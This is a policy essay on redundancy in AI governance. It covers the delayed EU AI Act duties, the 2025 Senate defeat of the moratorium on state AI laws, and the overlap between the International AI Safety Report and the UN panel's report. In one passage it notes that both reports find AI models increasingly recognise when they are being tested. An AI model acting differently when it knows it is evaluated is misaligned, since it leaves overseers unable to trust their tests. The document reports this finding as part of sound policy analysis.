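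One argument against the delay is that it leaves the people the law was meant to protect without that protection for longer. A job applicant rejected by a faulty system in early 2027 won't benefit from duties that begin that December. Companies could also have complied without the standards, since following them was always voluntary. The delay also gave more time to companies that had waited, after others had already spent money preparing for August 2026.

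Some of the harm from the delay is permanent. The duties generally don't apply to a system that was on the market before they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. Under the amending law, a provider that has sold one unit of a model by then can keep selling identical units under the same exemption. A hiring system first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, although they would have applied to it under the original date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but private employers' systems have no such deadline.

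The case for some delay was strong where companies had neither standards nor authorities to guide them. The case for the exemption was weaker, because the lack of standards in 2026 doesn't explain why a system sold in 2027 should stay exempt after standards arrive. Legislators could have given companies time by postponing the duties for those newer systems instead of exempting them permanently.

Some of the businesses that help draft the standards benefit when the duties start later. If late standards reliably lead to postponement, these businesses have less reason to compromise quickly before the next deadline. The amending law does at least set fixed dates. If it had tied the duties to completion of the standards, every month of disagreement would have delayed the duties by another month.

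### Would a second drafting body have helped?

A full duplicate would probably have helped very little. JTC 21 already depended on many newcomers, and the October 2025 plan gave the six late drafts to experts already active there. A rival committee would have needed the same experienced people, which could have slowed both. Money for more experts, or for more of their time, would have addressed this shortage directly. The Commission does offer some funding. According to its FAQ, one program has given more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts, though not only for work on AI.

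The second committee would also have needed agreement among many of the same countries, companies and civil society groups. Any disagreement among them about how much risk was acceptable would have delayed both texts, and so would the late changes to the Act.

If both committees had finished, their two risk management standards could have set different tests for the same hiring system. Companies might have chosen the easier one, and authorities would have had to learn both. The EU's AI standards also rely on each other, so a different definition in one could have required changes to the others. The Commission could have listed only one of the two risk management standards, but the other committee's members would have spent years reaching an agreement that nobody used.

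Duplication would have been more useful at the beginning. Two small teams could each have spent three months outlining the most difficult standard, and JTC 21 could then have chosen one outline or combined them. As with Nelson's aircraft prototypes, the extra work would have ended before the most demanding stage, which here was getting more than 20 countries to agree. The outlines would also have shown early which questions were likely to cause trouble.

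ETSI could instead have taken over one subject, such as cybersecurity, which would have divided the work rather than duplicated it. If ETSI had brought experts who weren't already in JTC 21, each committee would have had less to do. The two would still have had to keep their texts consistent, and a delay at ETSI would have left a gap that JTC 21 couldn't immediately fill.

The Commission couldn't have taken over a slow draft. In a January 2025 reply to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, it said it could only review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them (European Commission, 2025). Its staff attend JTC 21's meetings and comment on the work, but they don't write the text. Common specifications were its main way to supply the missing rules itself.

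The new dates give the Commission more time to use that power. The 2025 request expires on February 28, 2027, about nine months before the first high-risk duties begin. If the Commission decides by then which standards are unlikely to be ready, it could write common specifications only for those subjects. It would need to involve outside experts from the start. The specifications could be short, because the Commission must repeal them when the full standards are listed.

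## The 2025 Senate vote on state AI laws: many campaigns, one date

In 2025, opponents of a proposed US ban on state AI laws couldn't count on the kind of extension that European legislators could give a late committee. The ban was a clause in President Trump's budget bill, and they had to get it removed before the Senate passed the bill. Well over a hundred organizations tried, many of them with very similar letters. Early on July 1, the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

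The clause, usually called the moratorium, would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, including laws they had already passed. According to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, it would have blocked broad laws such as Colorado's and rules for particular uses of AI, but spared laws that promote AI development and general laws that also cover AI. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that nearly 100 state AI laws survived.

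A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the commerce committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. A state that enforced its AI laws would lose access to a $500 million fund. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired, because opponents could warn that the whole $42 billion broadband program was at risk.

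Supporters said that companies couldn't cope with different rules in every state, that the burden would help China, and that a pause would give Congress time to write a single national law. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of regulation.

Opponents replied that Congress had no such law ready and might not pass one in ten years. *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (The Markup, 2025) reports that the Republicans among them worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of states. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the moratorium would undo a child-protection law Texas had just passed, and that the state's legislature couldn't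 respond for two years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, asked why Congress couldn't wait until state laws caused trouble, or until it had a federal law to replace them. That is a strong reply, because the argument about 50 sets of rules is a much better case for a national law than for ten years without one.

### Seven weeks of letters

State officials objected first. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2025) pointed out that at least 45 states had introduced AI bills that year. In New York, 55 state legislators signed a separate letter (New York State Senate, *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and 50+ New York State Legislators Sign Letter*, 2025). Forty attorneys general called the measure irresponsible (StateScoop, *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium*), and Tennessee's was one of the four who led their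 letter (Legal Newsline, *State attorneys general oppose congressional ban on AI regulations*).

The House passed the bill anyway on May 22, by a single vote. Twelve days later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no. Party leaders might have found another vote or dropped the clause to win hers. But the public letters sent before the vote hadn't alerted a member whose vote could have changed the result, and a phone call to her office might have done more than another letter.

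Child-safety groups had joined in the day before the House vote. Common Sense Media (2025), Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led a coalition of 77 organizations, which had grown to more than 140 by late June, according to Encode AI (2025). In early June, 130 Republican state lawmakers, 129 Democrats and one independent signed a joint letter. Several advocacy organizations arranged it, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, publicized the letter in MacKenzie's post *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. Public Citizen publicized it the same day, according to MLex's *State lawmakers urge US Congress to reject AI preemption* (2025). The two groups also helped run the petition described in Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate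 to Let States Enforce* (2025).

More letters arrived in the final week. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) rejected any version of the moratorium. NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, joined a letter on behalf of states, cities and counties. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) reports that 17 Republican governors asked for the clause to be removed. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), whose members include the Service Employees International Union, warned senators that it would count the vote in its public ratings of them.

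| Date in 2025 | Who | Addressed to | Repetition and coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 14 | NCSL | Congress | The first of these letters; NCSL appealed to the Senate again on June 24 |
| May 15 | 55 New York legislators | House Speaker | Much the same case, from one state |
| May 16 | 40 attorneys general | Congress | Same request, from officials who enforce the laws; joint letter from both parties |
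| May 21 | 77 advocacy groups | Congressional leaders | Added child safety; four groups led the coalition and wrote to the Senate in June |
| June 3 | 260 state legislators | Senate | Repeated NCSL's case with signers from all 50 states; advocacy groups arranged it |
| June 17 | 60,000 petitioners | Senate | Added ordinary voters; at least five groups ran it together |
| June 25 | Civil rights and consumer groups | All senators | Largely repeated earlier letters; joint letter |
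| June 26 | State, city and county bodies | Leaders of both chambers | Added local government; joint letter |
| June 27 | 17 Republican governors | Republican leaders of both chambers | Same request, from the president's allies; joint letter |
| June 30 | More than 130 advocacy groups | Senate | New argument about the compromise text; joint letter |
| June 30 | The Leadership Conference | Each senator | Similar argument, with a threat to score the vote |

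These appeals were less independent than they looked. ARI, Common Sense Media, Encode and Public Citizen appear behind several of them, so an error in their shared reading of the bill could have spread to many letters. But coordination also reduced the work of repeating the appeal. Once a few groups had drafted a letter, another organization could sign it in an afternoon, which is far less work than running a second safety test or writing a second technical standard.

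### The compromise and its collapse

The opponents could also challenge the clause under the Senate's budget rules. In a June 26 memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, identified two ways the clause might break those rules. If the Senate's parliamentarian had agreed, opponents could have defeated the clause without persuading a single Republican, which made the memo better insurance than another letter to senators.

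On Sunday, June 29, Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the most outspoken Republican critic of the moratorium, to shorten it from ten years to five. The new text also named two kinds of law that Blackburn wanted to protect: child safety laws, and laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which guards recording artists against AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn agreed to the deal even though Tennessee's governor had signed the governors' letter and its attorney general had helped lead the earlier one.

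That night LawAI found a flaw in the text, which exempted the named laws only if they didn't put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. LawAI explained that a law against AI imitations of singers falls almost entirely on AI companies, so the exemption would probably fail in the case it was written for. The R Street Institute, which had proposed the moratorium in 2024, defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It read the new wording as only adding examples to the general laws that were already exempt.

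On Monday, EPIC (2025), a privacy group, pointed out the flaw, as did Public Citizen and Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* gathered similar statements, including one from ARI and one from a road-safety group worried about state rules for self-driving cars.

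A separate campaign started at eight that morning. Nguyen describes in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* how Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, persuaded the podcaster Steve Bannon to give him the first hour of Bannon's show. They told listeners to call their senators, and Davis later claimed that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. Davis also urged the White House to stay silent. At about eight in the evening Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and an hour later she filed an amendment to remove the moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as cosponsor.

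Removing the clause took 51 votes. If all 47 Democrats voted for the amendment, four Republicans had to join them. Nguyen counted three at that point, Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, which left the Senate at 50–50. A tie would have kept the clause in the bill unless the vice president voted to remove it. Susan Collins of Maine then became the fourth. At 10 p.m., Cruz was still telling reporters that the night was young. Lobbyists expected a statement from Trump at one in the morning that might have won Republicans back, but it never came, and the Senate voted at about four.

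### Assigning credit after a 99–1 vote

The amendment had 48 more votes than it needed, so no single senator's vote changed the result, and probably no single letter did either. If work matters only when the result would have been different without it, then nobody's work on the amendment mattered. By the same reasoning, neither Newton nor Leibniz gets credit for calculus, because each developed it independently.

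But the last 48 votes are poor evidence of what the campaigns had achieved. Republicans had little reason to defend a clause that was already lost, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, which supported the moratorium, seems right to interpret the vote as an agreement to drop the issue for the sake of the rest of the bill. Even Thom Tillis, who cast the only vote against removal, did so because he had decided to oppose every amendment, according to Mowshowitz.

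The chances looked very different on Monday. News From The States reported that Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson were also expected to oppose the moratorium. That made five possible Republican votes for removal besides Blackburn's: Hawley, Paul, Moran, Johnson and Collins. Suppose each was 70% likely to vote for removal, independently of the others. Removal needed at least four of the five without Blackburn, a 53% chance, but only three with her, an 84% chance. These odds are invented, and Blackburn's decision probably influenced the others too. Still, her vote could have raised the chance of removal by about 30 percentage points on Monday evening, though it made no difference by the time of the vote.

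It is much harder to establish who changed Blackburn's mind. Republican staffers and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the defeat. An official at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, also accepted this account, which lends it some support because AI safety groups had reason to claim the victory themselves. But Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her to leave the deal.

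IAPP's *A view from DC* instead traces Blackburn's reversal to the letter from more than 130 organizations about the flaw. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* credits LawAI's analysis, the groups that passed it to Senate leaders, and the calls from Bannon and Davis. Blackburn herself cited "problems with the language", as quoted in WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Her explanation fits the legal argument best, although she might have said the same thing if she had given in to pressure from a podcast.

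Nearly all the letters came before Blackburn made the deal, so they can't explain why she abandoned it a day later. They may explain why Cruz needed a deal at all, and why the coalition could collect more than 130 signatures for a new letter in a day. On Monday, the legal flaw may have given Blackburn a reason to withdraw, and Bannon's listeners may have made it politically safe to do so. The participants' accounts don't show whether she needed both, in which case each was decisive, or whether either would have been enough, in which case neither was.

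If the moratorium's opponents had lost the Senate vote, they might still have stopped it in the House. Greene had threatened to vote against the whole bill when it returned there. One of the moratorium's originators told Nguyen that many Republicans were too afraid of a primary challenge to carry out such threats, so this was a weak backup.

### Similar messages from different people

In the model with one regulator and one report, a second copy is useful only if the first fails to arrive. But the effect of a letter to a senator also depends on who signs it. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and her fellow governors told Republican leaders that they supported the rest of the budget bill and Trump's goals for AI, which a civil liberties group couldn't credibly have written. The governors made the same request as everyone else, but their letter made the opposition harder to dismiss as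 partisan.

Research on lobbying gives this some support. In *When Diversity Works* (2019), Wiebke Marie Junk compared lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in five European countries and found that varied membership helped mainly on issues that attracted a lot of attention. The moratorium was such an issue by late June. In mid-May, when some members of Congress didn't know it existed, alerting them was probably more urgent than broadening the coalition.

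Nothing suggests that the repetition did harm. But another letter making the same case from the same kind of organization probably added very little, especially after the attorneys general and the state legislators had written. Statements repeating LawAI's reading may have been more useful, because R Street was offering senators the opposite reading. But if the groups had borrowed LawAI's analysis, they did not independently confirm it. A second legal team working from the text alone would have been a better check.

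A varied coalition is also easier to divide. The compromise offered child-safety groups and artists most of what they wanted, and it might have worked if Cruz had written the exemptions properly. Transformer argues that a moratorium covering only laws against extreme AI risks would have passed. In that case, AI safety groups would have lost most of their allies at once, however long the list of signatures was in June. Nobody can test Transformer's claim, but it gives those groups a reason not to treat the coalition as permanent backup.

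### The supporters had backups too

The vote was a hard deadline only for the opponents. A moratorium passed in December would have served its supporters nearly as well as one passed in July, so they could try again. Tech Oversight's *Civil Rights Orgs Blast Big Tech's "Get-of-Jail-Free" Card* had reported in June that Cruz planned a separate bill if the budget route failed.

| Date | Attempt | What it would do | Position in December 2026 |
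|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Budget bill | Block most state AI laws for ten years, later five | Senate removed the clause |
| November–December 2025 | Annual defense bill | Limit state regulation of AI | Republicans dropped it |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive order | Sue states over AI laws and withhold some broadband money | In force |
| June 2026 | Draft House bill | Block state laws on developing AI models for three years | Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
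| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Treat some state AI laws as overridden where they conflict with federal rules | Proposed, not a statute |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Block new state duties on AI developers in three areas | One sponsor is rewriting it |

The defense bill was attractive because Congress has to pass one every year. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported the new attempt in November. Within a week, 36 attorneys general had written to Congress to oppose it (NAAG, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025), and Sanders was again among the Republican governors who objected (Justin, *Republican governors criticize Trump push to ban state AI rules*). The opponents won again, but Trump already had a draft executive order, which he had held back while Congress looked for a suitable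 bill (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). He signed an order a few days later.

An order is a weaker tool than a law, so it is a fallback in the same sense as the EU's common specifications. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But a fallback may work without a final ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued but before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have influenced that choice, though Colorado had other possible reasons, including industry complaints about cost.

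The White House also opposed individual state bills. In February 2026 it told a leader of the Utah Senate that an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill failed. Stopping a state bill has much the same effect as blocking enforcement after it becomes law, and it doesn't need a vote in Congress.

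In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would keep state protections for children but stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those duties are central to what AI safety groups have asked states to require, so the bill comes close to the split in the coalition that Transformer had warned about a year earlier.

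Then the Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Industry still wants a uniform standard. At a December 1 panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA said that conflicting state rules burden small companies most. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections instead.

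### The cost of defending every date

Supporters of a ban need to succeed only once, so opponents have to stop every attempt. If the opponents had a 90% chance of stopping each of five independent attempts, they would have a 59% chance of stopping all five. The supporters' later attempts are also duplicates, spread over time, and the supporters can learn from each failure. The proposals have also narrowed, from a ten-year ban on most state AI laws to a ban covering three areas of regulation, so the opponents' victories may have improved the terms even where they didn't prevent further attempts.

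Opponents can reuse much of their work. In June 2025 Fiefia called ten years "a lifetime in technology" (Pluribus News, *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*). In December 2026 he told Keith's panel that three years is a lifetime in AI. House members who opposed the defense-bill attempt cited the 40 attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers from the earlier fight (Matsui, 2025).

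Each new route still needs some new skills. The budget bill required knowledge of Senate rules, the executive order required constitutional lawyers, and the Federal Trade Commission's proposal required formal legal comments. If a small policy team spends six weeks on each of five deadlines in a year and a half, almost two-fifths of its time goes to proposals it only wants to stop. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from State Senator Michael Moore's office, records a fall in participation between the two letters from state legislators, from 260 signers in all 50 states to 203 in 42. This is weak evidence of fatigue, because the 2026 draft was also less sweeping.

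IAPP reported that Blackburn's reversal annoyed the leaders of both commerce committees, and that her bills on children's online safety and AI imitations had become much less likely to advance. Some of the groups that helped defeat the moratorium wanted those bills. In August 2025, technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to two political funds, which lets them pay for several campaigns at once.

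Small groups can't match that, but they can divide the work better. Most could share one letter and let each ally take it to the officials who trust that ally. On June 29, few groups could read a new legal text overnight, and LawAI could partly because its lawyers had been studying the clause for days. A second team that follows each bill just as closely would cost more than another signature, but it would be much more useful on a night when the first team misses something.

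## Two international reports on AI risk: overlap by agreement

AI safety groups can divide their work only if they know what the others are doing. They often don't, and the field has become more fragmented as concern about AI has grown. MxSchons' *The 2025 Peregrine Report* describes one attempt to map possible projects. Interviewers asked 48 experts at AI companies, government institutes and research organizations which projects would have a substantial impact within two years. They collected 208 proposals in eight areas and shared them with the OpenAI Foundation, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and other funders.

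The interviewers told the experts to assume unlimited money and talent. That is a good way to collect ideas, but it removes the main objection to duplication, because a funder with unlimited resources could pay for every project twice. Real funders have to choose, and two funders with the same list may both pay for the most attractive project, or each may leave it to the other.

A list of proposals also doesn't show which projects are already under way. Michael Dickens, who reviewed 34 areas of AI work for the research organization Rethink Priorities, called for repeated, fast scans of what exists and where money and people are concentrated. Such scans would help funders find gaps, but they wouldn't show how much overlap to keep. One of the older arguments in public administration is that reformers remove too much of it.

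### Overlap as a way to catch mistakes

The political scientist Martin Landau made that argument in 1969. He described an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder. The pilot explained that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is so redundant, and that redundancy also makes it adaptable.

Landau also thought overlap was necessary for finding errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his claim that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect them. If officials receive only one report, and it is on time but wrong, they have nothing to compare it with. If a second report reaches a different conclusion, they at least know that something needs checking. Landau warned managers that settling on one solution before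 they understand the problem is a false economy.

Redundancy is harder to achieve with organizations than with an airliner's backup parts, because organizations have opinions and decide how hard to work. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticized earlier research for treating what agencies do as given. In his model, agencies choose their own effort and may want different policies from the official who assigns the task. Each agency may slacken, and two agencies with the same bias may agree and still be wrong. A second report is therefore a better check if its writers would make different mistakes from the first report's writers.

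### Two reports in five months

Two international assessments of AI published in 2026 overlap substantially. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the UK. According to The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), the second edition appeared on February 3, in time for the India AI Impact Summit.

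The other is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, and the panel published the report on July 1, five days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva.

| | International AI Safety Report, second edition | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | World leaders at the 2023 summit | General Assembly resolution |
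| Authors | A chair and more than 30 writers | 40 panel members from 37 countries |
| Role of governments | More than 30 countries and organizations nominate advisers, who give technical feedback | The General Assembly appoints the members but does not approve their findings |
| Support | Secretariat from UK AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | Donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund; UN secretariat |
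| Scope | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Audience | Policymakers, starting with those at the India summit | UN member states, starting with those at the Geneva meeting |

Both groups summarize existing research, and neither recommends policies. Both discuss cyberattacks, manipulation, jobs and the possibility that people will lose control of AI systems.

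Of the two reports, only the Safety Report could have served as a backup in 2026. If the UN panel's report hadn't been ready for the Geneva meeting, delegates could have used the Safety Report instead. It would have been a weaker fallback, since it concentrates on risks and was already five months old. For example, it came out before Anthropic's April publications on Claude Mythos Preview, which the UN panel could cite. But if the Safety Report had been late for the India summit, the UN panel couldn't have provided a substitute, because it didn't first meet until March 3.

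The UN panel met its own deadline partly by delivering a smaller report. Leila Minkara, writing for the UN's information center in Washington, had said the panel would present its first annual report in Geneva. It instead presented a preliminary report, the product of three months' work, a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* says a fuller report is planned for 2027.

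The Safety Report's team had done much the same in 2024, when it presented an interim version at a summit in Seoul in May and then published the full first edition in January 2025. Preparing a short version as a fallback takes little extra work because the group has to write most of it anyway. But it doesn't protect against anything that stops the whole group, such as a funding failure or a dispute over its mandate.

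### The case for two reports

Before the UN panel existed, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* that the world needed two reports, because they thought no single process could meet all the demands that governments and scientists would place on it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the paper, which drew on a workshop Carnegie had held with researchers from Oxford.

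The first difficulty was scope. A report on advanced AI alone would frustrate countries that care more about sharing in the technology's benefits, but a report on everything would take longer and give governments more to argue about. The second was evidence. Official scientific reports usually rely on peer-reviewed papers, but much of the latest information about AI belongs to companies. The third was the role of governments. Officials who help write a report are more likely to accept its findings, but their involvement slows the work and may weaken the conclusions.

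Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed dividing these aims between two bodies. The UN would work closely with governments to produce a broad report every few years. This process would be modeled on the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, whose summaries need line-by-line approval from 195 governments and whose assessments typically take five to seven years. A separate group of independent scientists would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. The two reports would complement each other, so neither would be a spare copy in the sense of the earlier model.

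They suggested several ways to connect the two:

- a memorandum of understanding, in which the UN would formally request the independent report each year and explain how it would use it
- membership or observer status for each body in the other
- regular meetings and joint events
- shared advisers, experts or staff.

But they also warned against tying the two too closely. If the independent scientists had to wait for a UN decision before publishing, a dispute among governments could make them late. Pressure to agree on findings could compromise their independence. And if the UN relied on the independent report as its only source on advanced AI, countries that had no part in writing that report might reject the UN's conclusions as well.

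Any link between the two reports could cause both to fail, but some links are riskier than others. An observer who attends meetings adds very little risk of delay, while a rule that both reports must publish together makes each as slow as the slower one. If each independently had an 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance of publishing together on time would be only 64%. If they were kept separate, the chance that at least one would be ready on time would be 96%.

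### What the two bodies adopted

The UN didn't follow the main recommendation. Pouget and colleagues had advised it against a purely scientist-led process, which they feared would dilute the discussion of AI risks without gaining the legitimacy of government involvement. The General Assembly nevertheless created a panel close to that model. Its members serve in a personal capacity and report every year, and their findings are not subject to UN review or approval, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

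The panel has some political standing, because the General Assembly created it by consensus and its members come from every UN region. But the two bodies are more alike than the Carnegie paper proposed. Each is therefore a better substitute for the other, which weakens the argument that the world needs both because they do different jobs.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel. They left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered.

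That saved work, but it also removed a backup. When the narrower edition came out in February, the UN panel hadn't met. If the panel had failed to deliver in July, neither body would have published an assessment of AI's environmental impact in 2026. It would have been safer to keep a short chapter on each subject until the other body had published its own. The panel did deliver, although according to Mila it found the evidence on AI's environmental footprint too uneven for firm conclusions.

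Some subjects appear in only one of the two reports. The UN panel can't examine military uses of AI, and it treats military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate. The Safety Report has a section on biological and chemical risks, and a serious mistake there would be harder to catch than one about jobs, which both groups examined.

The bodies also adopted a one-way form of observer status, with a UN nominee on the advisory panel that reviews the Safety Report. The two bodies share advisers, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report as evidence that AI capabilities are still improving. Neither report's account of how it was made mentions a memorandum of understanding or a joint event.

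A memorandum may not have been necessary. Pouget and colleagues themselves cite the Stern Review, the UK government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. The UN drew on it without any formal arrangement because it was good and relevant. The UN panel's use of the Safety Report looks similar. An informal arrangement takes little effort and can't delay publication, but it gives neither side a right to expect anything from the other.

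Carnegie also recommended finding a permanent home for the independent report. It suggested a network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy countries) or the International Science Council. In February 2026 the secretariat was still at UK AISI and Mila. Leaving it there kept the report on schedule, but it also leaves the report vulnerable to a change in one government's priorities.

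The UN has said little in public about how its panel fits with the Safety Report. In its FAQ, it responds to the question of duplication by saying that the panel fills a gap no existing body addresses, and it contrasts the panel with one-off or time-limited reports. By then the Safety Report was in its second edition, and more than 100 experts had worked on it. A better answer would have been that the two overlap on some subjects and that this is useful.

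Nobody can yet tell whether Carnegie's warning about delay was right. The second Safety Report came out a month before the UN panel first met, so the panel couldn't have slowed it. The panel's next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027. If the Safety Report's team publishes again in early 2027, the two groups will be writing during the same months for the first time, and some people will be working on both reports.

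### How many people they share

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and has ultimate responsibility for it, and the UN panel's members elected him and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. None of the Safety Report's other writers is on the UN panel.

Three more of the 40 members listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members* have advised on the Safety Report, bringing the total to four, or 10%. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the second edition. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list from July 2025 lists Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee to the advisory panel.

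Amandeep Gill is the UN's nominee on the same list. He also coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, which supports the members but doesn't direct their scientific work. Mila, which Bengio founded, helps run the Safety Report, and several people from the Mila community contributed to the UN report.

A simple count probably understates the connection, because a chair influences a report more than any one of two dozen advisers does. The two groups also share some ideas. Both describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late, and both say that AI models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. The groups might have examined the evidence and reached these views independently, but they might also have read the same papers, or the UN panel might have read the Safety Report.

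Suppose each report has a 20% chance of missing an important risk. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If half of each report's chance of missing it comes from something they share, such as a gap in the published research, both will miss it about 11% of the time. That is nearly three times as often, though the second report still cuts the chance of a miss by nearly half.

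The overlap matters less for some subjects than for others. The UN panel includes specialists in children's rights, health and African languages, who would probably notice social harms that a group focused on advanced AI might miss. The panel also considers AI's benefits, which answers an Irish adviser's complaint that the Safety Report's 2024 interim version was "excessively negative" in tone. The two reports are probably less independent on the loss of control over AI, because relatively few people study the subject and Bengio is one of the most prominent.

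Separating the groups completely would have deprived the UN panel of the experience Bengio gained organizing a large scientific assessment for the Safety Report. The panel had only three months before a fixed deadline, so an experienced co-chair may have been more useful than a little extra independence. As a simple compromise, the shared members could recuse themselves from one report's review of the subjects they led in the other.

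### Working toward the same date

The two reports had different deadlines, so neither group had to decide whether to stop because the other was ahead. Groups with the same deadline need more explicit agreements. The four methods below take little work compared with a second report, but only some of them have been tried here.

| Method | Main cost | Record with the two reports |
|---|---|---|
| Announce intentions | Keeping the notice current; another group may rely on a plan that fails | The Safety Report's new scope; the UN panel's list of planned briefs |
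| Share inputs but not drafts | Preparing the material; a mistake in it reaches both groups | Published work shared, but drafts not kept apart |
| Agree a checkpoint for stopping | Work abandoned halfway; honest progress reports | None |
| Name who takes over | Keeping people available who may not be needed | Partial: the UK-led process continued while the UN set up its panel |

A notice of planned work can fit on a page, but to be useful to other groups it needs to include the exact subject, the delivery date and how many people have started. The UN panel has announced possible briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI governance. That helps others avoid the same subjects, but the list has no dates, so a group with evidence on child safety can't tell from it whether a brief will arrive before the vote it cares about.

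The second method is for the groups to share source material but write their reports separately. They might exchange reading lists, data and interview notes in the first month. This saves both groups time, and if they later disagree, they can see where the evidence is weak. If they exchange drafts early, each group is likely to adopt the other's framing, which makes the second report less useful as a check.

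The Safety Report's team didn't keep its drafts separate in this way. It sent a consolidated draft to its advisory panel, which had a UN nominee, and to its senior advisers, two of whom soon joined the UN panel. This was ordinary scientific review and probably removed some mistakes. Groups that want the benefits of both separation and review could write down their main findings first and then exchange drafts, if they have a few weeks to spare before the deadline.

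The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a more public version, in which UN working groups would release a report, and an update six months later, as preliminary drafts. The UN panel adopted something similar in its thematic briefs, but a regular cycle of public drafts is still only a proposal. Such a cycle would let outside groups use and correct the work sooner, but some of the published drafts would contain errors. For confidential company data, Pouget and colleagues suggested trusted intermediaries that would collect results from AI companies, anonymize them and pass them on. Other fields have used such intermediaries, but in AI risk assessment they were only a proposal. A bad data set from an intermediary could mislead everyone who received it.

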